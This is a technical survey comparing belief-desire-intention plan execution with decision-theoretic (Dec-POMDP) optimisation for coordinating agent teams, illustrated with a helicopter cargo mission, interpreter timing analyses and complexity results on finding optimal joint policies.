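# Decision-theoretic optimisation and BDI plan execution for coordinating agent teams

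## Two ways to run a team of agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that senses its surroundings and chooses actions. A team of agents works towards a common goal, and its members must coordinate their actions even though each observes only part of the situation. Researchers have built such teams for simulated military missions, disaster rescue and robot soccer, mostly using one of two approaches. In the first, called belief-desire-intention (BDI), people write plans in advance and each agent runs a program that matches its current beliefs against those plans. In the second, people describe the task as a probabilistic model with one numerical reward for the whole team, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest expected reward.

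Nair and Tambe (2005), in *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming*, use a task that suits both traditions. Several helicopters must carry valuable cargo through enemy terrain before a deadline, with a choice of three paths that differ in length and danger. Some helicopters fly ahead as scouts, and once they have cleared a path the transports can follow it more safely. A larger scouting party is safer but leaves fewer helicopters to carry cargo. If scouts crash, a transport may give up its load and take over the scouting. However, transports do not always observe what happens to scouts or receive the signal that a path is clear, so they may never learn of a crash. Even six identical helicopters can be divided among three scouting parties and a transport group in 84 ways.

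### Plans and commitment

In a BDI agent, a belief is a statement that the program currently treats as true, such as "the last scout has crashed". A desire, or goal, is a state of affairs that the agent should bring about. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to. Candidate plans are kept in a plan library, a set of recipes that people wrote beforehand, each with the conditions under which it applies. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, distinguish the recipes an agent merely knows from the plans it has adopted, which are its intentions.

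The philosopher Bratman had already developed a theory of intentions as parts of unfinished plans, and the 1988 paper turned it into a design for programs. The paper argues that agents should commit to plans because they have limited time to compute. Decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility (the average of how good the outcomes are, weighted by their probability). An ideal agent could compute this at every instant. A real agent needs time, and the longer it computes, the more likely the world is to change in ways that make its assumptions wrong. Committing to a plan reduces this work. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting stops weighing everything she could do that day. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes she will be there when she plans everything else.

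For this to work, plans must be fairly stable, since an agent that constantly reopens them saves nothing. They should also be partial, since detail about a distant future is mostly wasted. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's adopted plans, and the agent weighs only those that remain. A second mechanism, the filter override, lists conditions serious enough to reopen a plan anyway. They call an agent cautious when it reopens a plan and bold when it carries on.

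Reconsidering a plan and sticking to it can each be a mistake. Bratman and colleagues give the example of a repair robot that sets out to replace the tube in a faulty video display. If it finds that someone has turned the contrast down, it should reconsider, because turning a knob is far easier than fitting a tube. If it finds instead that the old tube can be repaired, and repair is only slightly better than replacement, the time it spends deciding may outweigh the gain from the better choice. A designer who tunes the override to avoid one kind of mistake gets more of the other. Bratman and colleagues argue from cases and don't measure how often it is better to stick to a plan. The answer presumably depends on how fast the world changes and how much time and computation deliberation takes.

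Nair and Tambe express the cargo mission as a BDI team plan. The developer writes a hierarchy of roles (a task force made up of a transport team and a scouting team of three parties) and a hierarchy of plans, and assigns roles to plans. The top plan, ExecuteMission, starts with the subplan DoScouting. Once that is complete, DoTransport runs in parallel with RemainingScouts, which brings the surviving scouts to the destination. Each plan has preconditions for starting it and conditions for ending it when the team has achieved its aim, can no longer achieve it, or no longer has a reason to.

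Every helicopter holds a copy of all this. When a transport observes that the last scout has crashed, it adds the belief that scouting has suffered a critical failure, and a new plan may then match its beliefs. This basic cycle comes from the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which *Planning Agents* dates to 1987 and names as the first implemented BDI architecture. The developer leaves it to a general coordination program, the interpreter, to work out who tells whom and who replaces a lost scout.

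### Acting together

That general program exists because writing the coordination by hand had worked badly. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes pilot agents for a company of up to eight attack helicopters in a military training simulator. Hand-written coordination was adequate for two or three pilots, but with more pilots and more complex missions it failed repeatedly in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one case, a lone scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home, abandoning the others at the battle position. Tambe lists nine such failures as a sample and does not give their frequency, so the list does not show how unreliable the system was overall. In most of them, an agent acted sensibly on what it knew, but no agent was required to make sure that the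 others knew it too.

The theory of joint intentions supplies that obligation. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers act at the same time and follow the same signals but are not a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) examines what a convoy has in addition. Suppose driver A leads driver B home, each intends to do his part, and each knows this of the other. If A realises that he does not know the way, he must give up the goal, and the arrangement lets him speed off without telling B. Even if this never happens, B may mistake an odd turn by A for a sign that it has, and go his own way.

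Their repair uses mutual belief. A group mutually believes a fact when every member believes it, every member believes that the others believe it, every member believes that the others believe that, and so on without end. Two agents have a joint commitment to a goal when three things hold:

- They mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal.
- They mutually believe that both want to reach it.
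- Until they mutually believe that they have reached it, that they never can, or that the reason for it has lapsed, they mutually believe that each holds it at least as a "weak goal".

An agent with a weak goal either is still pursuing the goal or has privately found out that the goal is achieved or impossible and is trying to make that mutually believed. In the version Tambe uses, finding out that the goal has become irrelevant also counts. A joint intention is a joint commitment to carry out an action while mutually believing, throughout, that the team is carrying it out.

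The definition needs the weak goal. A simpler definition would require everybody to keep the full goal until there is mutual belief that it is finished. That would fail as soon as one member privately learned that the goal was hopeless, because a rational agent cannot go on pursuing what it believes impossible. Under the weak goal, a member who privately discovers that the goal is finished or hopeless must tell the others instead of continuing to pursue it. In the cargo mission, a scout that has cleared a path must make sure the transports know, rather than just flying on to Y.

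However, agents cannot establish mutual belief in the strict sense by radio. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) explains why for common knowledge, which has the same endless nesting with knowledge in place of belief. Two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and B receives it. But A does not know that B received it, so A will not attack, and B can work this out. If B sends an acknowledgement, B does not know whether A received it. No number of acknowledgements removes this doubt, and any protocol that never lets one general attack alone guarantees that neither ever attacks.

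Even reliable messages cannot create common knowledge if their timing is slightly uncertain. Suppose both parties know that every message arrives within some short interval ε, but the message does not state when it was sent. After ε the sender knows that the receiver knows. After 2ε the sender knows that the receiver knows that the sender knows that the receiver knows. Each further level takes another ε, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the parties never reach it, however small ε is. But if they share a clock and the message states its sending time m, its sending becomes common knowledge at m + ε.

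Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief eventually, and they let agents abandon a goal through the reason attached to it, which might include an expiry date. Because beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be mistaken, a team can also reach mutual belief by assuming that its messages are delivered. Programs use a cruder version of mutual belief. In Nair and Tambe's system, an agent has a "mutual belief" when it privately believes that all its teammates believe the fact, with no further levels of nesting. This is usually enough, since most missions need little more, but it loses the guarantee that the logic provided.

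The other main BDI theory of teamwork is SharedPlans. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, explain it with two people, Kate and Dan, who make dinner together. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert jointly. To have a collaborative plan, a group needs mutual belief in a recipe, which may still be incomplete, and individual or shared plans for its parts. Each member must also intend that the others succeed in their parts. Kate intends *to* make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and then doing it. She intends *that* Dan succeed with the lasagna, so she leaves him the pan he needs and warns him of conflicts, but she is not committed to cooking it herself and need not know his recipe.

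Grosz and Kraus build SharedPlans from the attitudes of individuals, without a group mental state, partly because a group mental state seems to require that all possible teammates share one design. As a result, agents have to reason more. Under joint intentions, a scout reports a cleared path because the commitment directly requires it. Under SharedPlans, as Tambe points out, the scout must first infer that the team intends to advance next and cannot do so unless everyone knows the path is clear. Both theories specify how a designer should make agents behave, but neither is a program. Tambe's own system, STEAM, combines parts of each with a rule for deciding when a message is worth sending.

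### One reward for the whole team

The second tradition starts from the task and does not model the agents' mental attitudes. Its standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) gives the current definition. For the cargo mission, the model's components would be roughly as follows.

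- A finite set of agents, here the helicopters.
- A set of states *S*, where one state fixes everything relevant about the world at one moment: where each helicopter is, whether it still flies, which role it has, how much time has passed. A probability distribution *b*₀ describes the starting state.
- A set of actions for each agent. A scout advances and secures its position, while a transport waits, flies forward or turns scout. One action from each agent, taken together, makes a joint action **a**.
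- Transition probabilities *T*(*s*, **a**, *s′*), the chance that joint action **a** in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The risk of losing a scout on the short path goes here.
- A set of observations for each agent, with probabilities *O*(**a**, *s′*, **o**) that the team receives the combination **o** after reaching *s′*. A transport might see that a scout is intact, see that it is destroyed, or see nothing.
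- A joint reward *R*(*s*, **a**), one number for the whole team in each state and joint action. It could be high for cargo that arrives, and higher for cargo that arrives early.
- A horizon *H*, the number of decision steps over which the team adds up reward. Tasks with no fixed end use a discount factor instead, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy for one agent is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might have had. A history is the sequence of what the agent has observed so far and, in some versions, what it has done. A joint policy is one policy for each agent. During the mission, each helicopter consults only its own policy and its own history. Some researchers let a policy depend only on the latest observation, but Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse. For example, a transport that sees nothing now should behave differently if it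 saw a scout go down two steps ago.

The value of a joint policy π is the total reward the team can expect from it:

$$V(\pi)=E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\;\middle|\;\pi,b_0\right]$$

The value of a joint policy covers every way the mission could unfold. At each step, it is the immediate reward plus the values of the possible next situations, each weighted by the probability of the next state and of what each agent would observe in it. The optimal joint policy is the one with the highest value.

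A toy example with invented numbers shows how expected values can determine how many helicopters should scout. Suppose there are six helicopters and one path, each scout independently has a 60% chance of clearing it, and each transport delivers one unit of cargo only if at least one scout succeeds. One scout and five transports deliver an expected 0.6 × 5 = 3 units. Two scouts succeed with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so with four transports the expected delivery is 3.36 units. Three scouts and three transports deliver about 2.81. Two scouts are therefore best, but if each scout's chance rises to 90%, one is better. The author of a team plan has to make this choice by judgement, because a BDI plan attaches no number to either option. The real task is much harder because helicopters can crash midway, replacements are possible, and no agent sees everything.

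This last difficulty changes the mathematics. A single agent that cannot see the full state does not need to remember its whole history. It can keep a belief state, which in this literature means a probability for each possible state of the world (a different thing from the stored statements of a BDI agent). After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it updates the old probabilities *b* to new ones:

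$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(a,s',o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

The belief state summarises everything in the history that matters for choosing well. But updating it requires knowing the action *a*. In a team, the next state depends on the joint action, and each agent knows only its own part of that action.

Suppose a transport waiting at X has seen the only scout crash. The path is fairly likely to be clear in a few minutes if the other transport has already become a scout, but it has no chance of being clear if that transport is also waiting. Which is the case depends on whether the other pilot saw the crash and on what its policy prescribes if so. If the teammates' policies were fixed and known, an agent could in principle keep joint probabilities over states and teammates' histories. But the optimiser is still choosing those policies, and how good each one is depends on the others. As Nair and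 Tambe explain, policies in these models therefore refer to observation histories, and this is a large part of why finding the best joint policy is so much harder than the single-agent problem.

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, use nearly the same model under the name MTDP, and add messages that may carry a cost. They define a team as agents that share one joint reward and have no private goals. Joint commitment and mutual belief are not part of the definition. Both may help a team get a higher reward, but mutual belief has no value of its own. On this view, the convoy drivers should signal only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Pynadath and Tambe object that joint intentions theory prescribes mutual belief at key moments but ignores the cost of attaining it.

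This is a real disagreement about what teamwork is, but it matters less in practice than it might seem, because a commitment can be worth having for the reward it brings. The decision-theoretic side also relies on common knowledge. Pynadath and Tambe assume that every agent has the same model of the task, believes that the others have it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. A designer can arrange this fairly easily by loading the model into all the agents before launch, but it would be much harder for agents that first meet in the field.

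### What to compare

The obvious measure of a team's performance is its expected reward under the joint reward function. A BDI team can also be scored this way once someone has written such a function, because its plans and interpreter together determine what each agent does after each history, which makes them a policy. A policy's suboptimality is the difference between its expected reward and that of a stated better policy. A score computed from a model is only as accurate as the model's probabilities, and a policy optimised for wrong probabilities may get less reward in the real task than a rough plan.

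Computing time before the mission should be counted separately from computing time during it. Bratman's argument concerns time spent thinking while the world moves on, so it largely doesn't apply to an optimiser that finishes before take-off. The computation before execution can be enormous, though. Finding an optimal joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can guess and check in exponential time. A BDI team needs almost no computation in advance. During the mission its agents update their beliefs and match plans, and Nair and Tambe say the belief update takes constant or linear time in practical systems. An agent with a finished policy only has to look up its action, but the table may be large. With three possible observations per step, there are 59,049 different observation histories after ten steps.

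Human labour is the hardest of the four to measure and the easiest to leave out. In a BDI system, people write the plan library, and without a general model of teamwork they also write the coordination, one failure at a time. In a Dec-POMDP, they write the states, the probabilities and the reward. Nair and Tambe found that modellers can use an existing team plan to work out which features of the world the state must include, from the conditions the plan tests, and which actions to allow, from its roles. People still had to carry out this procedure by hand, and they needed expert judgement and data about the domain to specify the transition, observation and reward functions. They also had to add elapsed time to the state, because the reward depended on it and the plan had left it implicit.

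## Analysis: what a plan interpreter computes in each cycle

A BDI team does almost all its computing during the mission, in the loop that each agent's interpreter runs. PRS is a good case because its developers, including Michael Georgeff and François Ingrand, published the loop and derived a limit on how late the program can notice an event. *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System* (Georgeff and Ingrand, 1989) describes four stores of data that the interpreter works on: a database of current beliefs, a set of current goals, the plan library, and an intention structure, which holds the plans the agent has adopted and the order in which it must carry them out.

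### One pass through the loop

A PRS plan has a body, which lays out the steps, and an invocation condition, which specifies when the plan is useful. The condition contains a trigger, meaning an event such as a new belief or a new goal, and usually a context, meaning facts that must also hold. AgentSpeak, a language that Anand Rao distilled from PRS in 1996, has a compact notation for the same idea. A transport in the cargo mission might carry this invented plan:

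```
+crashed(S) : my_role(transport) & last_scout(S)
    <- drop_cargo; !scout(short_path).
```

The trigger is the new belief that some scout S has crashed. The context, after the colon, requires that this helicopter is a transport and that S was the last scout. The body, after the arrow, has one action and one subgoal (marked by the exclamation mark). One pass through the PRS loop then goes as follows.

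1. **New beliefs and goals arrive.** The transport's sensors add "scout 3 has crashed" to the database. Goals can arrive too, from a teammate's request or from a plan that posted a subgoal in the previous pass.
2. **The interpreter matches them against the plan library.** It looks for plans whose triggers fit the new items and checks the contexts of those plans. The plans that pass both tests are applicable.
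3. **It selects a plan.** If several are applicable and the agent has no information about which is better, it picks one at random.
4. **It extends the intention structure.** A plan that responds to a new belief or an outside request becomes a new intention, placed where the interpreter will execute it next. A plan that serves a subgoal joins the intention that posted the subgoal, much as one subroutine calls another.
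5. **It executes one step.** The interpreter takes an intention that is ready to run and either performs its next action, posts its next subgoal or records a new belief. Then it starts again.

In this pass the transport only drops its cargo. It posts the subgoal of scouting the short path in the next pass, and a radio message that arrives in between could trigger a different plan first. However, once the agent has chosen a method for reaching a goal, PRS by default keeps to it, even if the world changes and a better one becomes available. If the method fails, PRS tries each of the other applicable plans once, and drops the goal if they all fail.

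The matching in the second step uses only unification, which finds values for variables that make two expressions identical. For example, the trigger `crashed(S)` unifies with the belief `crashed(scout3)` when S is scout3. This comparison of symbols is quick, whereas deducing new facts from old ones can take unlimited time. PRS expresses beliefs in first-order logic, where a search for a proof may never end, and Georgeff and Ingrand point out that they could not guarantee reactivity if the interpreter made arbitrary deductions.

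The drawback is that the agent can miss what its own beliefs imply. Suppose its database contains the facts that scout 3 has crashed and that scout 3 was alone on the short path. A plan with the trigger "the short path has no scout" will not run, because that third fact is not in the database. The developer must either write a plan that infers it or build the inference into the belief-update function, as Nair and Tambe do for critical failures.

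### How long an event can wait

Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, distinguish reaction time from response time. Reaction time, which their guarantee covers, is how long the program takes to notice an event. Response time runs until the program has finished everything it does about the event.

The worst moment for an event to occur is just after the interpreter has begun an action. The event must wait for that action to finish, and then for the interpreter to match it along with whatever else arrived in the meantime. Let *p* be the longest time that any primitive action takes, *t* the longest time needed to find the applicable plans for one event, and *n* the largest number of events per unit of time. If *y* events arrive during the longest possible delay Δ, then

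$$\Delta = p + y\,t,\qquad y = n\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta=\frac{p}{1-nt}\quad\text{provided } nt<1.$$

With invented values of 0.1 seconds for *p* and 0.01 seconds for *t*, the delay is at most 0.2 seconds at 50 events per second and 1 second at 90. At 100 events per second, new events arrive as fast as the interpreter can match them, and the delay no longer has a guaranteed limit.

The result assumes that every primitive action is short. The programmer has to ensure this, for example by making "set course for the next waypoint" a single action rather than "fly to Y". In PRS's main application, handling faults in a space shuttle's thrusters, Ingrand and Georgeff found a limit of one second satisfactory. The result also assumes that the time *t* is bounded, which holds because the library is finite and matching involves no deduction.

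The third assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that events arrive fairly evenly. Otherwise, *y* does not equal *n*Δ. If all 50 of a second's events arrive at once, just after an action has begun, the interpreter needs 0.1 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.6 seconds to process them, three times the calculated limit. Emergencies tend to set off many alarms together in this way. If a burst of *b* events can arrive on top of the steady rate, the numerator becomes *p* + *bt*, so the limit is higher but still finite.

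Measurements on the shuttle application are consistent with the general pattern. On a Sun workstation, with code compiled without optimisation, the internal delays before PRS began to act averaged a few sixtieths of a second and stayed under one second. Ingrand and Georgeff found response times very hard to interpret because many of the plans are designed to wait for an event, such as a drop in pressure or an astronaut flipping a switch.

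An agent may notice an event without acting on it, because the basic loop adopts at most one plan per pass. If two alarms arrive together and each triggers a plan, some other mechanism must ensure that the agent adopts both.

### Plans about plans

PRS handles this with metalevel plans. They have the same format as other plans, but they work on the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. Typical triggers are several plans being applicable, an attempt to reach a goal failing, or a suspended intention becoming active again.

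After matching, the interpreter records a new belief that lists the applicable plans. Like any other belief, this one can trigger plans. If it triggers metalevel plans, the interpreter replaces the list with those plans and matches again, repeating until nothing new is applicable. It then picks a plan at random from the last non-empty list. If the library has one metalevel plan for choosing between "replace the scout" and "wait for the other transport to do it", that plan runs first and makes the choice.

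A metalevel plan can contain any decision procedure, however long it takes. The interpreter still executes the plan one step at a time and checks for events between steps, so the limit on reaction time still holds. Ingrand and Georgeff contrast this with systems that deliberate in one uninterruptible block, where the slowest decision procedure determines how late the system may notice an event. How often metalevel plans run also determines whether an agent is bold or cautious in the sense of Bratman and colleagues.

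But a transport that deliberates for ten minutes about replacing a scout leaves the path unscouted for those ten minutes, even though it notices every message that arrives. Ingrand and Georgeff concede that response time has no limit in general and offer two remedies. The developer can require every decision procedure to finish within a fixed time, or write a scheduling plan, with its own guaranteed running time, that interrupts deliberation and acts on the best answer so far. Both remedies limit how long the agent can take to act, but not how bad its decision may be.

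In Ingrand and Georgeff's simplified loop, a metalevel plan with the condition "at least one plan is applicable" would count itself as applicable and trigger itself endlessly, so the interpreter would never act. The selector in the shuttle application avoids this by requiring more than one applicable plan. The guarantee on reaction time therefore also depends on carefully written conditions in the metalevel plans, which the formula does not include.

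### Is the cost per update nearly constant?

The constant or linear time that Nair and Tambe give is for belief update alone. Matching beliefs to plans is a separate step, so it does not follow that a plan interpreter takes near-constant time per update.

The time needed to update beliefs depends on the data structures used. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) gives pseudocode for a modern cycle, in which the update routine looks up every incoming percept among the beliefs and every belief among the percepts. With 200 beliefs and 50 percepts stored as plain lists, this takes up to 20,000 comparisons. With hash tables, which find an item without searching through the rest, it takes 250 look-ups. The work grows linearly with the number of beliefs and percepts if the programmer chooses sensible data structures.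 It is constant only if the sensors report just the changes and the number of changes is fixed.

The number of comparisons needed for matching depends on more variables. Suppose an agent has 100 plans and 200 beliefs, and two events arrive per cycle. Each event fits the triggers of five plans, and each of those plans has three conditions in its context. An interpreter without an index compares each event with all 100 triggers, then each of the 15 conditions with all 200 beliefs, for a total of 2 × (100 + 15 × 200) = 6,200 comparisons per cycle. The table gives this count after various changes to the example.

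| Change to the agent | Comparisons per cycle |
|---|---:|
| None | 6,200 |
| 100 more plans, for unrelated events | 6,400 |
| 100 more plans, as alternatives for the same events | 12,400 |
| Twice as many beliefs | 12,200 |
| Twice as many events | 12,400 |
| Twice as many alternatives, beliefs and events | 48,800 |

The work grows roughly with the product of the numbers of beliefs, events and alternative plans, so doubling all three makes it almost eight times as large. Plans for unrelated events add little work, and an index on triggers, which PRS had, reduces it further. Conditions that share variables can take much more work. If a plan needs a helicopter, a path that it can reach and a signal about that path, an interpreter that doesn't index its beliefs may have to try 200 × 200 × 200, or 8 million, combinations of them. If it sorts beliefs by kind, it has only 18 pairs of helicopter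 and path to check for a team with six helicopters and three paths.

None of these counts depends on the mission's horizon, and teammates increase them only by adding beliefs and messages. This is an advantage over a policy table, whose size multiplies with every step.

The rate of events can still overwhelm an agent. Pantoja et al. (2016) explain in *ARGO* that Jason, a widely used AgentSpeak interpreter written in Java, generates an event for each perception, so a robot with several sensors can get stuck updating its beliefs. The problem is worse in the cycle that Bordini and colleagues print, where the agent may handle only one event for each action it executes, than in PRS, which matches all new events before acting. If every action took the full 0.1 seconds of the earlier example and matching took 0.01 seconds, an agent handling one event per action would fall behind at about 9 events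 per second, while the PRS loop could handle nearly 100. The programmer can reduce the effect by writing an event-selection function that picks urgent events first.

Modern languages also relax the ban on deduction. Bordini and colleagues note that checking a plan's context may involve testing whether it follows logically from the agent's beliefs. Jason, for example, allows rules that define one belief in terms of others. Programmers therefore don't have to write a plan for every small inference, but matching time then depends on the rules, and PRS's guarantee does not automatically carry over.

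### Timings of agent languages

The newest detailed timings come from Karaduman, Tezel and Challenger (2025), in *High-level reasoning while low-level actuation in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They implemented three control tasks (scaling a computer network, cleaning robots and a production line) in Jason, C++ and other languages. The tasks had 9, 27 and 36 rules, and they then multiplied those numbers by three and by ten. They timed each program from just before it sensed its environment until it acted.

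They tested the rules in two arrangements. In the flat one, all the rules were alternative plans for one goal. In the nested one, each plan posted a subgoal that called the next plan, in some versions for the whole set and in others for half of it. The average times for ordinary Jason on the production line were:

| Computer | Flat plans | Nested subgoals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Laptop-class PC | 6.5 ms | 150 ms |
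| Raspberry Pi 3 (a small, cheap computer) | 34 ms | 341 ms |

For flat plans, "near-constant" is a fair description. Jason's times stayed fairly steady as the number of plans grew, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 ms on the PC. But the test was an easy one because the added plans were copies of existing ones, so an interpreter that stopped at the first applicable plan would have had little extra work.

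Nested subgoals don't follow this pattern, because each subgoal is a new event that the interpreter must match. A chain of 36 subgoals therefore takes at least 36 rounds of matching. The PC's 150 ms is roughly 4 to 8 ms per level, close to the time for one flat decision. Karaduman and colleagues suggest at most five nested calls to stay under 100 ms, and ten to stay around it, which they call a subjective judgement. This limit is awkward for BDI programming because programmers keep plan libraries readable mainly by breaking goals into subgoals.

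Jason is also slower than ordinary code. Over all the flat tests on both computers, Jason averaged 12.0 ms and C++ 0.8 ms. The nested averages were 181 ms and 15 ms. A Jason version whose contexts used belief rules averaged 17.3 ms on the flat tests, but it also handled degrees of truth, so the rules may not account for the whole difference. Earlier measurements summarised by Karaduman and colleagues put an average Jason reasoning cycle at 5.5 ms on a laptop, 10 ms on a Raspberry Pi 4 and 550 ms on the first Raspberry Pi. All of these times are negligible for helicopters that choose a path every few minutes, but even the flat plans on a PC leave little margin for a controller that must act within 10 ms.

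How the programmer organises the plans also affects running time. Bordini and colleagues timed an agent that announces tasks, collects bids from eleven other agents and awards each task to a winner. Ordinary Jason tested its bid-handling plans whenever an early reply came in, before those plans could apply. It also ran a check that took longer as the number of active intentions grew. A version that attached the bid-handling plans to the goal of collecting bids avoided both and ran faster, and its total time grew linearly with the number of simultaneous negotiations. The researchers acknowledge that the speed-up may be specific to this application.

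Such timings are the longest or average delays observed, and a slower run is always possible. *RT BDI* (2020) criticises current BDI models because they reason "about time and not in time". Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues argue that even BDI systems that claim to work in real time lack an explicit representation of time, so they ignore how long their decisions take and may become late or unresponsive when overloaded. Both groups respond by building methods from real-time computing into the agent's loop.

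### What the plan's author has to supply

The loop needs little computation, largely because the basic interpreter never estimates how likely a plan is to succeed or how much reward it would bring. Suppose that, in the toy example of six helicopters, the library contains plans for sending one, two or three scouts, all of them applicable, and no metalevel plan to choose among them. A random choice then delivers about 3.06 units of cargo on average, 9% less than always sending two scouts, and the agent cannot detect the loss.

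The interpreter also does not check whether two intentions interfere with each other. Georgeff and Ingrand, in *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, give an example with two pressure sensors on one tank. One sensor has jammed at 170 psi, and the other correctly shows 245. A plan for answering requests would average the two and report 207. Another plan would find the faulty sensor and exclude it. Both plans are applicable, but the agent reports the right pressure only if it runs the fault check first. It does so because the developers labelled certain plans "safety handlers" and wrote a metalevel plan that puts these ahead of everything else. Without that metalevel plan, the interpreter's loop would not connect the two tasks.

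A defender of BDI can reply that whoever wrote the plans has already done this reasoning, and that each plan records the conclusion that certain steps work well in certain circumstances. Georgeff and Ingrand similarly describe a plan as a fact about the "results and utility" of acting in a certain way under certain conditions. They also note that the planning component can be quite weak when it has a rich library of plans to draw on. In the shuttle application, it chose among plans using little more than their priority and how they had been invoked.

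This reply is good where people have long experience of the task and have written down what works, as they had for shuttle malfunctions. It is weaker where the right choice depends on quantities that vary between missions. In the toy example, the best number of scouts changed with each scout's chance of clearing the path. A plan written for one value will be wrong for others, and the interpreter will run it anyway. The plan's author can add a condition about danger, but then needs further conditions for the deadline, team size and the chance of a lost signal, and each new condition multiplies the cases to think through.

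Conflicts between plans raise the same difficulty, since a library of 100 plans has 4,950 pairs that might interfere. A general rule such as "safety handlers first" covers many pairs without anyone examining each one, but it will sometimes give the wrong order.

In PRS, a metalevel plan could compute the expected reward of each applicable plan, and Ingrand and Georgeff intended to try decision-analysis techniques there. Other researchers have added look-ahead to the interpreter itself. Either way, someone has to supply probabilities and a reward function, which the basic loop does not need, and the agent has to spend time on the calculation during the mission.

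## Complexity results: what it costs to optimise joint reward

An optimiser can calculate expected rewards before the mission so that the agents don't have to. It must then choose from an enormous number of joint policies, even for tiny tasks.

### Counting joint policies

Oliehoek and Visser (2010), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Collaboration*, use a firefighting task small enough to count by hand. Two agents fight fires in a row of three houses. Each house has a fire level of 0, 1 or 2, and at every step the team loses reward equal to the sum of the levels. Each agent chooses one house per step and sees either flames or no flames there. It sees flames with probability 0.2 if the house isn't burning, 0.5 at level 1 and 0.8 at level 2.

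Each agent thus has three actions and two observations. Over three steps, its policy must give an action for the start, for each of the two possible first observations, and for each of the four possible pairs of observations. That makes seven situations with three choices in each, or 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. The team has 2,187² = 4,782,969 joint policies. For *n* agents with *A* actions, *O* observations and a horizon of *T* steps, the number is

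$$\left(A^{\,(O^T-1)/(O-1)}\right)^{n}$$

The fraction in the exponent counts the observation histories. For two agents with three actions and two observations, the numbers grow as follows.

| Horizon | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

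A computer that scored a million joint policies per second would take five seconds to score them all at horizon 3, six and a half years at horizon 4, and about 10¹⁶ years at horizon 5. The number of joint policies grows more slowly with added agents than with added steps. Six agents at horizon 3 have about 10²⁰ joint policies, while two agents at horizon 6 have about 10⁶⁰.

The count includes only an agent's observations. Its full history also includes its actions, which would give 36 histories at the third step instead of four. The actions can be left out because an agent that follows a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations, and Oliehoek and Visser note that some deterministic joint policy is always optimal.

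An optimal joint policy can look simple. In one for three steps of firefighting, one agent goes to the middle house, stays there for the second step and then moves to house 1, whatever it sees. The other starts at house 3, then stays if it sees flames and goes to house 1 if it doesn't. For its last step, it goes to house 1 if its first observation was flames and to the middle house otherwise. An experienced firefighter might have written this down as a plan, but it is hard to know that none of the other 4.8 million joint policies is better.

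A problem with many candidate solutions is not necessarily hard. A single agent that sees the full state also has an astronomical number of policies, but it can find the best one by working backwards from the last step, state by state. Complexity theory addresses whether a team has a similar shortcut.

### Why there is no general shortcut

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best joint policy for every Dec-POMDP with two or more agents. The paper considers a yes-or-no question: given a Dec-POMDP and a number *K*, does any joint policy have an expected reward of at least *K*? Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question. The paper proves that the question is NEXP-complete, meaning that it is in NEXP and is at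 least as hard as every other problem in NEXP.

A machine that could guess a good joint policy could write it down and calculate its expected reward in exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). This part of the proof requires the horizon to be shorter than the number of states, because otherwise the policy might be too long to write down in that time.

The other step is to show that the problem is as hard as any problem in the class, using a tiling puzzle. Suppose someone has to cover a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares with tiles of a few types. One list gives the pairs of types that may lie side by side, another gives the pairs that may lie one above the other, and the top left square needs a particular type. The puzzle takes only a few lines to state, because the number 1,024 is short, but a solution has about a million entries. Complexity theorists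 already knew that deciding whether such puzzles have a solution is NEXP-complete.

Bernstein and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a task for two agents:

1. Random coin flips pick two squares on the board, one bit at a time. Each agent sees the bits of only one square. For this board, the phase takes 40 steps.
2. Each agent names a tile type for the square it saw.
3. The team receives a reward of 0 if the two answers could belong to one correct tiling, and −1 if they could not. If the squares are the same, the types must match. If they are neighbours, the pair must be on the relevant list. If the first square is the top left one, its type must be the required one.

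The state of the task includes only how the squares are related, for example whether they are equal or adjacent, which keeps the model about as short as the puzzle. Including the squares themselves would take far too many states.

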